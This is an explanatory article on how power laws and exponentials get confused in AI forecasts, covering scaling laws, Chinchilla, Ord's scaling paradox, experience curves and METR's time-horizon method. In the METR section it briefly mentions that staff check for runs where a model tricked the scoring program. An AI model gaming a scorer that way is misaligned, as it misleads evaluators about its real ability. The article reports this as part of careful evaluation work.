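# Power laws, exponentials and the misreading of AI growth curves in public and policy forecasts

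## What is the difference between a power law and an exponential, and how does it show on a chart?

Large language models, the systems behind products such as ChatGPT and Claude, have improved quickly since 2020, largely because their developers have trained them with more and more computing power. Forecasters often fit a curve to that past improvement and extend it. A model's prediction error falls roughly as a power law as computing power increases, so each added unit of computing power reduces the error by less than the one before. Some measures of the same progress look exponential when plotted over time, because computing power has itself grown exponentially. Journalists, lawmakers and investors often confuse the two curves, which makes some forecasts too high and others too low.

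### Two formulas

A quantity grows exponentially when it grows by the same percentage in each equal period. The formula is y = k·r^t, where k is the starting value, t is the number of periods and r is the growth factor per period. A savings account at 5% annual interest has r = 1.05, and it doubles in about 14 years whether it holds a hundred dollars or a million. This constant doubling time, equal to ln 2 / ln r, identifies an exponential. Exponential growth can be slow. An economy that grows by a steady 1% a year takes about 70 years to double.

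One of the best-known exponentials in AI comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. METR estimates a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled human needs for tasks that the model completes half of the time. According to Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), the horizon was doubling every seven months in METR's first results. At that rate, it grows by a factor of about 3.3 in one year and 10.8 in two.

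A power law is a relation of the form y = k·x^n, in which one quantity varies as a fixed power of another. The area of a square is a power law in the length of its side, with n = 2, so doubling the side always quadruples the area. In a power law, multiplying x by a fixed factor always multiplies y by a fixed factor, whereas in an exponential, adding a fixed amount to x multiplies y by a fixed factor. If n is between 0 and 1, y grows more and more slowly as x increases, and if n is negative, y shrinks.

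The percentage growth rate of a power law in time falls as time passes. The slope of t^n is n·t^(n−1), and dividing that by t^n gives a growth rate of n/t. A quantity that follows t^3 is growing at 30% a year in year 10, 10% a year in year 30 and 3% a year in year 100. Each doubling takes about 26% of the time already elapsed, or 2.6 years starting from year 10 and 26 years starting from year 100. A forecast that extends a power law therefore depends on which year is chosen as year zero, while an exponential has the same growth rate wherever the count begins.

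The table sets a cubic power law, x^3, beside an exponential that doubles at every step, 2^x.

| x | x^3 | 2^x | Growth of x^3 over the last step | Growth of 2^x over the last step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 4 | 700% | 100% |
| 5 | 125 | 32 | 95% | 100% |
| 9 | 729 | 512 | 42% | 100% |
| 10 | 1,000 | 1,024 | 37% | 100% |
| 15 | 3,375 | 32,768 | 23% | 100% |
| 20 | 8,000 | 1,048,576 | 17% | 100% |

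The cubic x^3 is larger than the exponential 2^x from x = 2 to x = 9, and four times as large at x = 4. At x = 10 the exponential is 2.4% larger, and at x = 20 it is 131 times as large. A bigger exponent in the power law delays the crossing, so x^10 stays ahead of 2^x until x is about 59. Any exponential r^x with r above 1 eventually overtakes any power law, but the crossing may come well after the period a forecaster cares about.

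Forecasters have also confused these two curves outside AI. In the 1980s most modellers expected AIDS cases in the United States to rise exponentially. According to *The Western Africa Ebola Virus Disease Epidemic*, a study of case counts from a later outbreak, the cumulative number of AIDS cases instead grew as the cube of time, which is a power law. The simplest epidemic models assume that infected people mix freely with everyone else, so that each case keeps producing new ones at the same rate, but HIV spread through much narrower networks of close contact.

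### Four charts

Equal distances on a linear axis represent equal additions (0, 10, 20, 30), while on a logarithmic axis they represent equal multiplications (1, 10, 100, 1,000). Each of a chart's two axes can be either kind, which makes four combinations.

| Chart | Logarithmic axis | 2^x looks | x^3 looks | What a straight rising line means |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | Neither | Curved upward | Curved upward | Each equal step in x adds the same amount to y |
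| Semi-log | Vertical | Straight | Steep at first, then flatter | Each equal step in x multiplies y by the same factor: an exponential |
| Log-log | Both | Curved upward | Straight | Each tenfold increase in x multiplies y by the same factor: a power law |
| Log-x | Horizontal | Curved upward, very sharply | Curved upward | Each tenfold increase in x adds the same amount to y |

The straight lines come from taking logarithms. (The logarithm of a number is the power of 10 that gives it, so the logarithm of 1,000 is 3.) For an exponential, log y = log k + t·log r, a straight line in t. For a power law, log y = log k + n·log x, a straight line in log x whose slope is the exponent n. So on a semi-log chart, 2^x rises by the same height between x = 10 and x = 20 as between 0 and 10, while the cubic, x³, rises three tenfold steps between x = 1 and x = 10 and less than one between 10 and 20.

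The table above is for quantities that grow. Statistics texts sometimes show these shapes upside down. *Probability Distributions in Complex Systems* (2007), for example, shows an exponential bending downward on a log-log chart, because its exponentials are distributions that fall towards zero.

Charts with a logarithmic horizontal axis are rare in most fields, and the name "log-x chart" is recent. Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* (2025), an essay from a research group that works on the transition to advanced AI, proposed it because the standard terms, "log-linear" and "linear-log", are easy to confuse. The essay also points out that a logarithmic vertical axis makes growth look tamer than it is, while a logarithmic horizontal axis makes returns look better than they are. The usual chart of Moore's law, for example, shows a rise from thousands of transistors on a chip to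 tens of billions as a modest straight line. When OpenAI introduced its o1 model in September 2024, it published charts in which the model's accuracy on AIME, a hard mathematics contest for high-school students, rose steadily with computing power. But the horizontal axes had no numbers and were logarithmic, so each further gain of the same size required multiplying the computing power again.

The meaning of a straight line depends on the chart's axes. A rising straight line shows growth by a constant amount when both axes are linear, compounding growth when only the y-axis is logarithmic, and sharply diminishing returns when only the x-axis is logarithmic.

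Even when the axes are read correctly, points can fall near a straight line without coming from the matching formula. Any smooth curve looks straight over a small enough stretch, as *Methods and Techniques of Complex Systems Science* warns, and for some curves that are not power laws the stretch can cover several factors of ten. *Power-law distributions in empirical data* (2007) says a roughly straight log-log plot is necessary for a power law but by no means sufficient. Both works are about statistical distributions, such as how often events of a given size occur, but the same geometry applies to a curve of AI progress.

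### What AI charts measure

Many charts in this field have pretraining loss on the vertical axis. Pretraining is the first stage of building a language model, in which the model learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) across a very large body of text. Pretraining loss measures how badly it predicts text it has not seen, so lower is better. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". The model reads the first three words and assigns a probability to "chocolate". The loss is the average, over every token in the test text, of the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave that token. A model that always gave the right token a probability of one half would have a loss of 0.69, and one that always gave it one in twenty would have a loss of 3.0.

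Log-perplexity, another name for the same number, covers only the first stage of training. Kaplan (2026) notes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that the measure does not depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model learns skills such as writing code and solving science problems.

A scaling law is a measured relation, usually close to a power law, between a model's loss and its size, its training data or the computing power spent on it. The same Jared Kaplan, now chief science officer of the AI company Anthropic, led the work that made the term famous. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained models of many sizes, from fewer than a thousand parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to 1.5 billion. When data and model size were not holding the model back, they found that

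L = (C₀ / C)^0.05

where L is the loss, C is the computing power used in training and C₀ is a constant that depends on details of the text data. The relation held over eight factors of ten in computing power. They added that the trend must flatten at some point, since it would otherwise carry the loss towards zero.

With an exponent of 0.05, doubling the computing power lowers the loss by only about 3.4%, and a tenfold increase lowers it by about 11%. Halving the loss takes twenty doublings, a factor of roughly a million. This is hard to see at a glance on the original log-log chart, where the loss runs in a straight line from the top left corner to the bottom right. Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* (2025) traces that impression to the axes. The horizontal axis spans many factors of ten and the vertical axis only about half of one factor of ten, but the plot stretches both to fill the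 frame. A reader has to work out the exponent from the numbers, because any power law with a negative exponent would have run from corner to corner.

A vertical axis that looks linear can mislead when the quantity plotted is already a logarithm, as log-perplexity is. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), released the company's internal loss measurements in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. Writing for METR, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) drew two straight segments through them in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, with log-perplexity falling by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that. Equal yearly drops in log-perplexity are equal percentage drops in perplexity, about 2% a year before the break and 14% a year after it, so each segment is a straight line on a plot of log-perplexity and a decaying exponential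 on a plot of perplexity.

A model's measured time horizon rises roughly as ten to the power of its total score on METR's tasks, according to *general capability and capabilities generally have no good y*. Each equal gain in score therefore multiplies the horizon by the same factor, so a reader could call the same run of models steady or explosive depending on whether score or horizon is plotted.

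### Growth that changes its rate

Arguments about AI also involve the sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that starts like an exponential and flattens towards a ceiling. In the usual example, the logistic curve, the growth rate falls in proportion to the share of the ceiling already reached. At 1% of the ceiling, the quantity still grows at 99% of its starting rate, so the early part is almost impossible to tell from an exponential. Ge and colleagues fitted a sigmoid to METR's time horizons in February 2026. The Astral Codex Ten blog essay *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* cites that fit as an example of calling the bend too early. It argues that all exponentials end as sigmoids, but not necessarily at the moment someone is analysing them.

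In hyperbolic growth, the doubling time keeps shrinking, so the formula reaches infinity at a finite date. The curve 1/(10 − t) doubles between t = 0 and t = 5, again by 7.5 and again by 8.75, and is undefined at t = 10. No physical quantity does this. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), which models AI systems taking over a growing share of AI research, growth speeds up only for a phase, before limits set in first on the growth rate and then on the level of capability.

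### What a wrong curve does to a forecast

Choosing the wrong curve damages a forecaster's calibration as well as their accuracy. A forecaster is calibrated if events they give an 80% chance happen about 80% of the time, and their 90% ranges contain the true value about nine times in ten. Suppose a forecaster has seen only the values of x^3 and 2^x near x = 10, where the two almost coincide, and picks the cubic. A range of 7,000 to 9,000 for x = 20 would look generous to anyone relying on it. If the exponential was the right curve, the true value is about 1.05 million, more than a hundred times the top of the range.

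For AI, choosing between a power law and an exponential is harder because the horizontal axis is also in question. Raschka, looking at OpenAI's chart of loss by date, wished for the same plot with training computation on the horizontal axis. Which curve does AI progress follow when plotted against the date, money or computing power, and how does choosing the wrong one affect a forecast?

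## How does a power law in computing power become an exponential over time?

If computing power grows exponentially, a scaling law implies that the loss falls exponentially over time. If computing power grows by a fixed amount each year, the loss follows a power law in time, and if it stays constant, so does the loss. The scaling law doesn't include time, so anyone forecasting the loss in 2028 also has to assume how much computing power developers will use that year.

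### The derivation

The simplest scaling law is

L = k·C^(−a)

where L is again the loss, C is the computing power, and k and a are positive constants. Suppose developers multiply their computing power by the same factor every year. Then

C = C₀·e^(gt)

where C₀ is the amount in year zero, t is the number of years since then, and g is the natural logarithm of the yearly factor. (If computing power quadruples every year, g is ln 4, or about 1.39.) Putting the second formula into the first gives

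L = (k·C₀^(−a))·e^(−agt)

The part in brackets is the loss in year zero. The rest decays exponentially at the rate a·g, the exponent of the scaling law multiplied by the growth rate of the input. Each added unit of computing power still lowers the loss by less than the one before, but developers add far more units each year, so the loss falls by the same percentage every year.

A chart of loss against dates shows only the product a·g, and very different values of a and g can have the same product. If a is 0.05 and computing power quadruples every year, the loss falls by 6.7% a year. The loss falls at the same rate if a is 0.10 and computing power only doubles every year. The difference would appear only if the growth of computing power changed. For instance, if computing power in the second case also began to quadruple every year, the loss would fall by about 13% a year.

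Now suppose a developer adds the same amount of computing power each year, equal to what it started with, so that C = C₀·(1 + t). The same law then gives

L = (k·C₀^(−a))·(1 + t)^(−a)

which is a power law in time. With a = 0.05 the loss falls by 3.4% in the first year and by 0.5% in the tenth.

AI measures that form a straight line against computing power on a log-x chart follow S = p + q·ln C, where S is the measure and C is computing power. If computing power grows exponentially, ln C = ln C₀ + gt, so S rises linearly with time. The same exponential growth in computing power can therefore make one measure grow exponentially and another linearly.

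### How long it takes to halve the loss

Kaplan and colleagues measured the exponent of 0.05 in 2020 on models that are tiny by current standards, and later work has revised it, but it is still useful for showing the sizes involved. At that exponent, halving the loss takes twenty doublings of computing power, and the time those doublings take depends entirely on how fast computing power grows.

| How computing power grows | Fall in loss each year | Time to halve the loss |
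|---|---|---|
| 3 times a year | 5.3% | 12.6 years |
| 4 times a year | 6.7% | 10 years |
| 12 times a year | 11.7% | 5.6 years |
| By the starting amount each year | 3.4% in the first year, 0.5% in the tenth | About a million years |

Halving the loss is a big improvement. If it falls from 3.0 to 1.5, the geometric average of the probabilities that the model gives to the right tokens rises from about 5% to about 22%.

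The row for 12 times a year shows effective compute, which is computing power multiplied by the gain from more efficient algorithms. Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* cites estimates by the research institute Epoch AI that computing power for leading models had been growing by a factor of 4 a year, while better algorithms had been dividing the computing power needed for a given result by about 3 a year. Together, these multiply effective compute by about 12 a year. Their growth rates add in the exponent of the formula, so computing power supplies about 56% of the yearly progress and algorithms about 44%. The row for 3 times a year describes a developer that stops adding computing power and relies on algorithms continuing to improve at the same pace. A forecaster who confuses the raw and effective figures gets the halving time wrong by a factor of almost two.

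### The part of the loss that no computing power removes

In practice the loss cannot keep halving. After the words "I really like", many different words could follow, and even a perfect predictor would often give the right one a low probability. The loss that remains for a perfect predictor is the irreducible loss. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on the theory of deep learning, therefore gives the basic scaling law as

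L = L∞ + A·C^(−α)

where L∞ is the irreducible loss, A is a constant and α is the exponent. The law of 2020 had no such floor. *Scaling Laws for Linear Complexity Language Models* (2024) lists several later studies that added one because it fitted the data better. With the floor in place, only the excess loss, L − L∞, decays exponentially as computing power grows exponentially. The total loss levels off, even though nothing about the underlying process has changed.

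The best-known estimate of the floor comes from *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), by Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues at DeepMind. They trained more than 400 models to learn how to divide a fixed amount of computing power between a bigger model and more training text. Kaplan and colleagues had advised using most of any increase to enlarge the model. For ten times the computing power, they recommended a model 5.5 times as large and only 1.8 times as much text. Hoffmann and colleagues found that size and text should grow in equal proportion. To test this, they trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. It outperformed DeepMind's earlier model Gopher, which had four times as many parameters and was trained with the same computing power on about a fifth of the text.

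Their fitted formula is

L = 1.69 + 406.4/N^0.34 + 410.7/D^0.28

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The constant 1.69 should correspond to the unpredictability of natural text. For a model of Chinchilla's size and training data, the formula gives a loss of about 1.94, of which only 0.25 lies above the floor. So on this fit no amount of computing power could lower the loss by more than about 13%, whereas the law of 2020 allowed a halving for a million times the computing power.

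The fit also changes how much an increase in computing power appears to help. Ten times the computing power, divided equally between model size and training text, would lower the total loss by about 3.7% but the excess loss, the part above the floor, by 29%. Halving the excess would take about a hundred times the computing power, or a little over three years if computing power grows fourfold a year. The exponent for the excess is about 0.15, three times the 2020 figure. To compare two exponents for the scaling law, a reader needs to know whether the researchers subtracted a floor first.

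The floor is uncertain because researchers infer it by extending a curve well past their data. Hoffmann and colleagues found that the lowest loss for each amount of computing power traces a curve on a log-log chart. They fitted a straight line to each of the smallest, middle and largest thirds of the points, and the lines gave different forecasts. Many of the models behind the 2020 law had fewer than 100 million parameters, while most models in the 2022 study had more than 500 million. *From Approximation to Emergence* therefore treats a scaling law as a local empirical model, valid for the range where researchers measured it.

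### Ord's scaling paradox

The philosopher Toby Ord wrote *The Scaling Paradox* for Forethought in January 2025 to explain why AI scaling looks both extremely impressive and extremely unimpressive. Models had improved very quickly, and most people in the field credited the extra computing power. Yet the scaling laws that led companies to buy that computing power show very poor returns from it.

Ord thinks the stretched axes of the 2020 charts and the log-x charts for o1 hide how much computing power the gains take. For o1, steady gains require exponentially growing computing power. Computer scientists usually take that pattern as a sign that a problem is intractable, at least with the method in use. It is typical of brute force, in which a program tries every possible answer.

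The 2020 law is less severe than that, but still severe. Ord restates it by defining accuracy as one divided by the loss, so that halving the loss doubles the accuracy. Accuracy then grows as the 1/20th power of computing power, so computing power has to grow as the 20th power of accuracy. A 10% improvement in accuracy takes 1.1^20, or about 6.7, times the computing power. The number of parameters has to grow as the 13th power of accuracy and the amount of text as the 11th. Computer scientists often call a problem tractable if the computation it needs grows as some fixed power of its size, but the powers they have in mind are rarely above 3.

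OpenAI's models follow the same pattern. GPT-3 took about 70 times as much computing power to train as GPT-2, and GPT-4 about 70 times as much as GPT-3. Under the 2020 law, 70 times the computing power lowers the loss by about 19%. Each model could do far more than the one before, but in most fields people would expect a large improvement from 70 times the resources.

Ord adds that the curve of loss against computing power in the Chinchilla study is not quite straight on a log-log chart, so the computing power needed to improve accuracy grows even faster than a power law. This is correct for accuracy as he defines it, which is one divided by the loss, but the result depends partly on that definition. If the loss cannot go below 1.69, accuracy cannot go above 0.59, and any curve that approaches a ceiling must bend, even if the loss above 1.69 keeps falling as a perfect power law. The measure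 also does not show how much a small drop in loss is worth. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, notes that improvements in loss have accompanied advances in reasoning, mathematics and cybersecurity.

There is a stronger objection to Ord's claim that better algorithms only divide the resources needed by a constant, about 3 each year, and leave the 20th power unchanged. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tested this by training Transformers, the design behind current language models, and LSTMs, the design they displaced, at a range of sizes. The Transformer needed 7.9 times less computing power than the LSTM to reach an easy loss target and 29 times less to reach a harder one, which is evidence that the two designs have different exponents. Most of the smaller improvements since 2017 behaved as Ord described,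 with roughly the same gain at every scale. The models in these experiments had at most 29 million parameters, so the conclusions about large models rest on extrapolation.

The factors of 4 and 3 may also not be independent. If some algorithms help only in large training runs, the factor of 3 is partly a result of the factor of 4 and would shrink if computing power stopped growing. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives an invented example in which a technique might save a factor of 1.1 in a small run and a factor of 4 in one a hundred thousand times larger. Davidson expects the effect to be small in the companies' own figures, guessing that they measure their algorithmic progress every few months, over which the scale of training changes little.

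Ord gives several reasons why scaling may still have made sense for companies. When the scaling laws appeared, the largest training runs were cheap by the standards of a big company, so there was room to spend thousands of times more. The law was also predictable, which let companies plan. And the benefits might grow much faster than accuracy does. A system that could do more than half of all human work would justify enormous spending, and if each generation of models earns enough to pay for the next, a company can keep scaling until it runs short of electricity, chips or data. At some level of ability, AI systems might also begin to find better algorithms themselves. The inefficiency could even be a hopeful sign, because the human brain learns from far less text than a language model does, so better methods must be possible.

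He resolves this by arguing that progress per year has been impressive because spending has grown so quickly, while progress per dollar has probably been getting worse on most measures.

### Wright's law and Moore's law

Students of technology ran into the same ambiguity long before AI. In 1936 the engineer Theodore Wright proposed what is now called Wright's law, that the unit cost of an aeroplane falls as a power of the number built so far, so each doubling of cumulative production cuts the cost by the same percentage. Under Moore's law, in its general form, cost falls exponentially with time. Wright's law seems to attribute progress to what people learn by making things, while Moore's seems to attribute it to the passage of time, whatever anyone does.

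Devendra Sahal pointed out in 1979 that the two laws coincide if production grows exponentially. Suppose cost falls as e^(−mt) and cumulative production grows as e^(gt). Eliminating t gives cost proportional to cumulative production raised to the power −m/g, which is Wright's law. Conversely, if Wright's law holds and cumulative production grows at the rate g, cost falls exponentially at a yearly rate m equal to the law's exponent multiplied by g. The loss of a language model falls at the rate a·g in the same way.

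Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, checked this on 62 technologies, including transistors, solar panels, aluminium and beer, each with 10 to 39 years of data. For every year in the data, they fitted each law to the earlier years, forecast the later ones and measured the error, a method called hindcasting. Wright's law did best, but Moore's law came close behind because cumulative production had grown roughly exponentially in almost every case. For each technology, they also compared the exponent measured directly with the one given by Sahal's formula, and the two agreed closely.

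Wright's law and Moore's law give different forecasts when the growth rate of production changes. Suppose cost falls by 20% with each doubling of cumulative production, and production doubles every two years. Over ten years, both laws predict that cost will fall to 33% of its starting level. Now suppose that growth slows, and production doubles only once in the following decade. Wright's law predicts a further fall of 20%, while Moore's law predicts a further fall of 67% because its formula depends only on time.

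Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017), in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, extended the result to noisy data on 51 products and technologies. They proved that if production grows at a constant rate, the two laws have the same expected forecasting errors. Wright's law can do much better only if production has grown unevenly, because otherwise the data don't show how cost responds to production. Most industries grow too smoothly for that. They conclude that Moore's law is more convenient for business-as-usual forecasts, but that a policymaker who wants to know what happens if production speeds up or slows down needs Wright's law, and needs changes in production to actually cause the changes in cost.

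The link between experience and cost may not be causal everywhere. Lafond and colleagues cite research by Magee and others, who found areas of technology where costs fell exponentially even though experience, measured by the number of new patents each year, did not grow exponentially. Something other than the measured input was driving progress in those areas.

### Four misreadings

People who read charts of AI progress make four mistakes that come from mixing up these curves.

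One misreading is to treat growth over time as a property of the technology when it depends on the growth of the inputs. Under the 2020 law, the loss halves every 10 years if computing power grows by a factor of 4 a year, but every 34 years if that growth slows to a factor of 1.5. A forecaster who knows only the 10-year halving time might expect it to continue. Estimates of algorithmic progress can have the same problem. Gundlach and colleagues note that researchers usually measure this progress per year, although the computing power behind notable models grew by a factor of about 4.1 a year over the same period and may explain most of the measured gains. They also show that, when gains depend on scale, progress can look exponential compared with one older algorithm and be zero compared with another.

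Readers can also mistake a straight line on a log-x chart, or on a log-log chart like those from 2020, for constant returns. Suppose a model's score rises by 10 points with every tenfold increase in computing power. If the line starts at 1 unit of computing power, the first 10-point gain takes 9 more units, the second takes 90 more, and the third takes 900 more. On a log-x chart, all three gains look the same.

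The opposite mistake is to see ordinary diminishing returns as a halt. If a developer uses ten times as much computing power and the loss falls by 4%, a headline writer may report that scaling has stopped working, but the Chinchilla formula predicts almost exactly that fall. If scaling had stopped working, the loss would be clearly above the value that the law gives for that much computing power. Progress can still slow while the law holds, because nobody can quadruple computing power every year forever. In *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread* (Tremlett and Ord, 2026), a public question-and-answer session about his essays, Ord said in February 2026 that adding more chips to pretraining was becoming less effective as a way to get more useful models, but that he was neutral on whether the scaling laws themselves would continue to hold. He expected a noticeable slowdown from 2027, though Cotra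 and Denain later calculated that OpenAI's loss had begun to fall about seven times faster in February 2026.

The remaining mistake is to infer the growth of one quantity from the growth of another. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss, but Lorica reports that they scored 127 and 149 on a measure of capability. According to Kaplan, loss is a good guide to how strong a model will be just after pretraining. But much of o3's gain came from reinforcement learning, which pretraining loss does not reflect.

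The same error appears in claims about revenue. OpenAI published a pair of charts in which its computing power and its revenue each roughly tripled every year, and wrote that investment in computing power leads to better models, wider use and more revenue. Ord objected in the Tremlett and Ord thread that this implies a power law with an exponent of about 1 between computing power and revenue, compared with 0.05 between computing power and loss. He thought it more likely that growing revenue determined how much computing power OpenAI could afford. By Sahal's algebra, any two quantities that grow exponentially over the same years fit a power law with each other, whether or not one causes the other, so the charts cannot show which explanation is right.

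## Can the data show which curve AI progress follows?

Over a short stretch, a power law and an exponential can fit the same data almost equally well. For example, the power law t^6 and the exponential 46,656·e^(t−6) both have a value of 46,656 and a slope of 46,656 at t = 6.

| t | t^6 | Matching exponential | Exponential divided by power law |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 729 | 2,323 | 3.2 |
| 5 | 15,625 | 17,164 | 1.10 |
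| 6 | 46,656 | 46,656 | 1.00 |
| 7 | 117,649 | 126,824 | 1.08 |
| 9 | 531,441 | 937,111 | 1.76 |
| 12 | 2,985,984 | 18,822,374 | 6.3 |

Between t = 5 and t = 7 the power law grows 7.5-fold, yet the two curves stay within 10% of each other. A forecaster with data only for years 5 to 7, and measurement errors of about 10%, would have no good statistical reason to prefer either curve, but the exponential forecast for year 12 would be 6.3 times as large as the power-law forecast.

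Measurements of AI models have errors much larger than 10%. Most of this argument concerns METR's time horizon series, so it matters how METR builds it.

### How METR measures a time horizon

A percentage score on a test cannot go above 100, so it has to flatten eventually, even if the ability it measures keeps improving. METR designed the time horizon partly to avoid this limit, because task length has no maximum.

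METR describes the method in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. It starts with a suite of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The current suite has 228 tasks, such as implementing a function or training a classifier. Each task has written instructions and a program that scores the result, so nobody has to judge the answers.

METR then pays professionals, who have about five years of experience on average, to do the tasks as fast as they can. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the times of the successful attempts. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, by the statisticians Nguyen and Fithian (2026), reports that a task typically gets about four human attempts, and that METR lacks a valid timing for 29% of the tasks and uses an expert's estimate instead. The professionals start each task without knowing the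 project, so a two-hour task is one that a new hire or a freelancer could do in two hours. Someone who already knew the project would probably finish sooner.

Next, METR connects the AI model to software that lets it use tools and work through many steps, and runs it six times on each task. Staff also look for runs in which the model tricked the scoring program. The results give a success rate for each task, and METR fits a logistic curve to them:

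ln(p / (1 − p)) = α − β·log₂ t

Here p is the chance that the model completes a task, t is how long the task takes a human, and α and β are the two fitted parameters. The left side is the logarithm of the odds of success. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which p is one half. The left side is then zero, so the horizon is 2^(α/β).

Suppose a model has a 50% horizon of two hours and β is 0.6 (an invented value). Every doubling of task length multiplies the odds of success by e^(−0.6), or about 0.55. The curve then gives a 65% chance of success on one-hour tasks and a 35% chance on four-hour tasks. It crosses 80% at about 24 minutes, which is the model's 80% horizon. METR publishes both the 50% and 80% horizons and finds that they follow very similar trends. It does not publish a 99% horizon, because that would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken ones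 would distort the result.

AI agents are usually several times faster than humans on the tasks they complete, so a two-hour horizon doesn't mean that the model works for two hours. It also doesn't mean that the model has an even chance on each two-hour task. OpenAI's GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

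Last, METR plots the horizons of the leading models against their release dates on a semi-log chart and fits a straight line, whose slope gives the doubling time. In METR's original study, the line accounted for 98% of the variation in the logarithm of the horizon. Release dates enter the calculation only at this step, so the earlier steps don't force the points onto an exponential.

The logistic curve in this method describes how one model's performance varies with task length. It is unrelated to the logistic curve that some forecasters fit to the change in horizons over the years.

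### How fast the horizon doubles

METR first estimated, in March 2025, that the length of tasks AI can complete had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Later estimates show faster doubling. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (Greenblatt, 2025) splits the series by year. The most recent figure followed METR's update to its chart on November 20, 2026. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report by The Information that the doubling time is now about 3.6 months, and that models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a human about a work week.

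| Period | Source of the estimate | Doubling time | Growth in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 to early 2025 | METR | About 7 months | 3.3 times |
| 2024 | Greenblatt | About 185 days | 3.9 times |
| January to August 2025 | Greenblatt | About 135 days | 6.5 times |
| Latest, November 2026 | The Information, through Faisal | About 3.6 months | 10 times |

(Faisal also gives roughly four months as the figure from METR's original chart, which was seven.)

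Forecasters who agree that the curve is exponential can still differ by a factor of three after one year because they measured its slope over different periods. If the horizon is 40 hours now, doubling every seven months would take it to about 130 hours in a year, while doubling every 3.6 months would take it to about 400.

A doubling time that has fallen from seven months to less than four also means that no single exponential fits the whole series. The horizon may have moved to a steeper exponential at some date. Epoch AI found a clear acceleration in several measures of AI capability that seems to coincide with the first reasoning models in 2024, which developers trained to work through a problem in steps before answering. Alternatively, the doubling time may keep shrinking, as in hyperbolic growth. Epoch AI had few benchmarks that covered a long enough run of models to test for such changes,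 and those it had leaned towards programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers.

The doubling time is nevertheless the most robust number in METR's data. In *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, the blogger ErnestScribbler (2026) redid the analysis without treating the human timings as exact. Those timings come from only a few people, and METR's method leaves out failed human attempts. Including the failures raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. A systematic error as large as the typical variation between people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis.

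If all the human timings are too long by the same factor, so are all the horizons. On a semi-log chart, this moves every point up by the same distance and leaves the slope of the line unchanged. An error that grows with task length would tilt the line. That could happen if METR tended to give harder tasks to stronger people, and ErnestScribbler had no data to check this.

New tasks haven't changed the estimates much either. When METR (2026) moved to a larger task suite that January, it re-estimated the horizons of 14 of its 33 models, and the new values generally fell within the old margins of error.

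### Linear, hyperbolic and logistic fits

METR's March 2025 paper compared a straight line, an exponential and a hyperbola as fits over time for models released between early 2019 and March 2025. The exponential fitted much better than the other two. Most of the shorter doubling times in the table come from after that period, so the result is evidence against hyperbolic growth only up to March 2025.

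METR says it does not fit a logistic curve because it has seen no sign of the growth slowing, and because fitting only the early part of such a curve gives almost no information about its ceiling. Suppose two quantities start at 1 and grow along logistic curves at the same initial pace, one with a ceiling of 100 and the other with a ceiling of 1,000. By the time a pure exponential would have reached 5, the first is at 4.81 and the second at 4.98, a difference of less than 4%. A measurement error larger than that could change the estimated ceiling by a factor of ten or more.

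Ge and colleagues addressed this disagreement in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (February 2026), using METR's own results for 15 leading models, from GPT-2 in February 2019 to GPT-5.1 Codex Max in November 2025. METR had reported that a sigmoid fitted to its data would not bend until far in the future. The sigmoid that Ge and colleagues fitted had its inflection point, where growth stops speeding up and starts to slow, on June 6, 2025, before their data ended. Its mean squared error, the average of the squared gaps between the curve and the data, was 27, compared with 340 for METR's exponential.

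Much of that gap comes from how each fit measures error. METR fits the logarithm of the horizon, so a 50% miss counts the same at four minutes as at four hours. Ge and colleagues fitted their sigmoid to the horizon itself, so each miss counts by the square of its size in minutes. GPT-4's horizon was about 4 minutes, so a 50% miss is 2 minutes, which squares to 4. GPT-5's was 137 minutes, so a miss of only 10% is 13.7 minutes, which squares to about 188. Such a fit mostly follows the last few models and can almost ignore the early ones, which provide the evidence for an exponential over many doublings. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that this makes the comparison unfair, and that they tested every curve on the data used to fit it.

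The more interesting part of their paper is a second model, which splits a model's horizon into two factors:

horizon = γ₁ · base · (1 + γ₂ · reasoning)

The base factor represents gains from pretraining and ordinary fine-tuning, while the reasoning factor applies only to models trained to reason. Each factor follows its own sigmoid over time, and γ₁ and γ₂ set how much each contributes. The fitted base curve has its inflection point on November 21, 2024, and the reasoning curve has its own on June 6, 2026. On this account, progress looks like a smooth exponential but consists of two successive S-curves. It holds that base models were levelling off because scaling had become too expensive, and that reasoning kept the total rising.

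They support this with a theorem about the product of several sigmoids with evenly spaced inflection points. The product grows exponentially until the first inflection, then more slowly as each factor levels off, and stops growing after the last one. In the theorem all the factors are growing from the start, so the product's growth rate can only fall. That would lengthen doubling times, but METR's have shortened. The fitted model's growth can speed up for a while, but only because the reasoning factor switches on in 2024.

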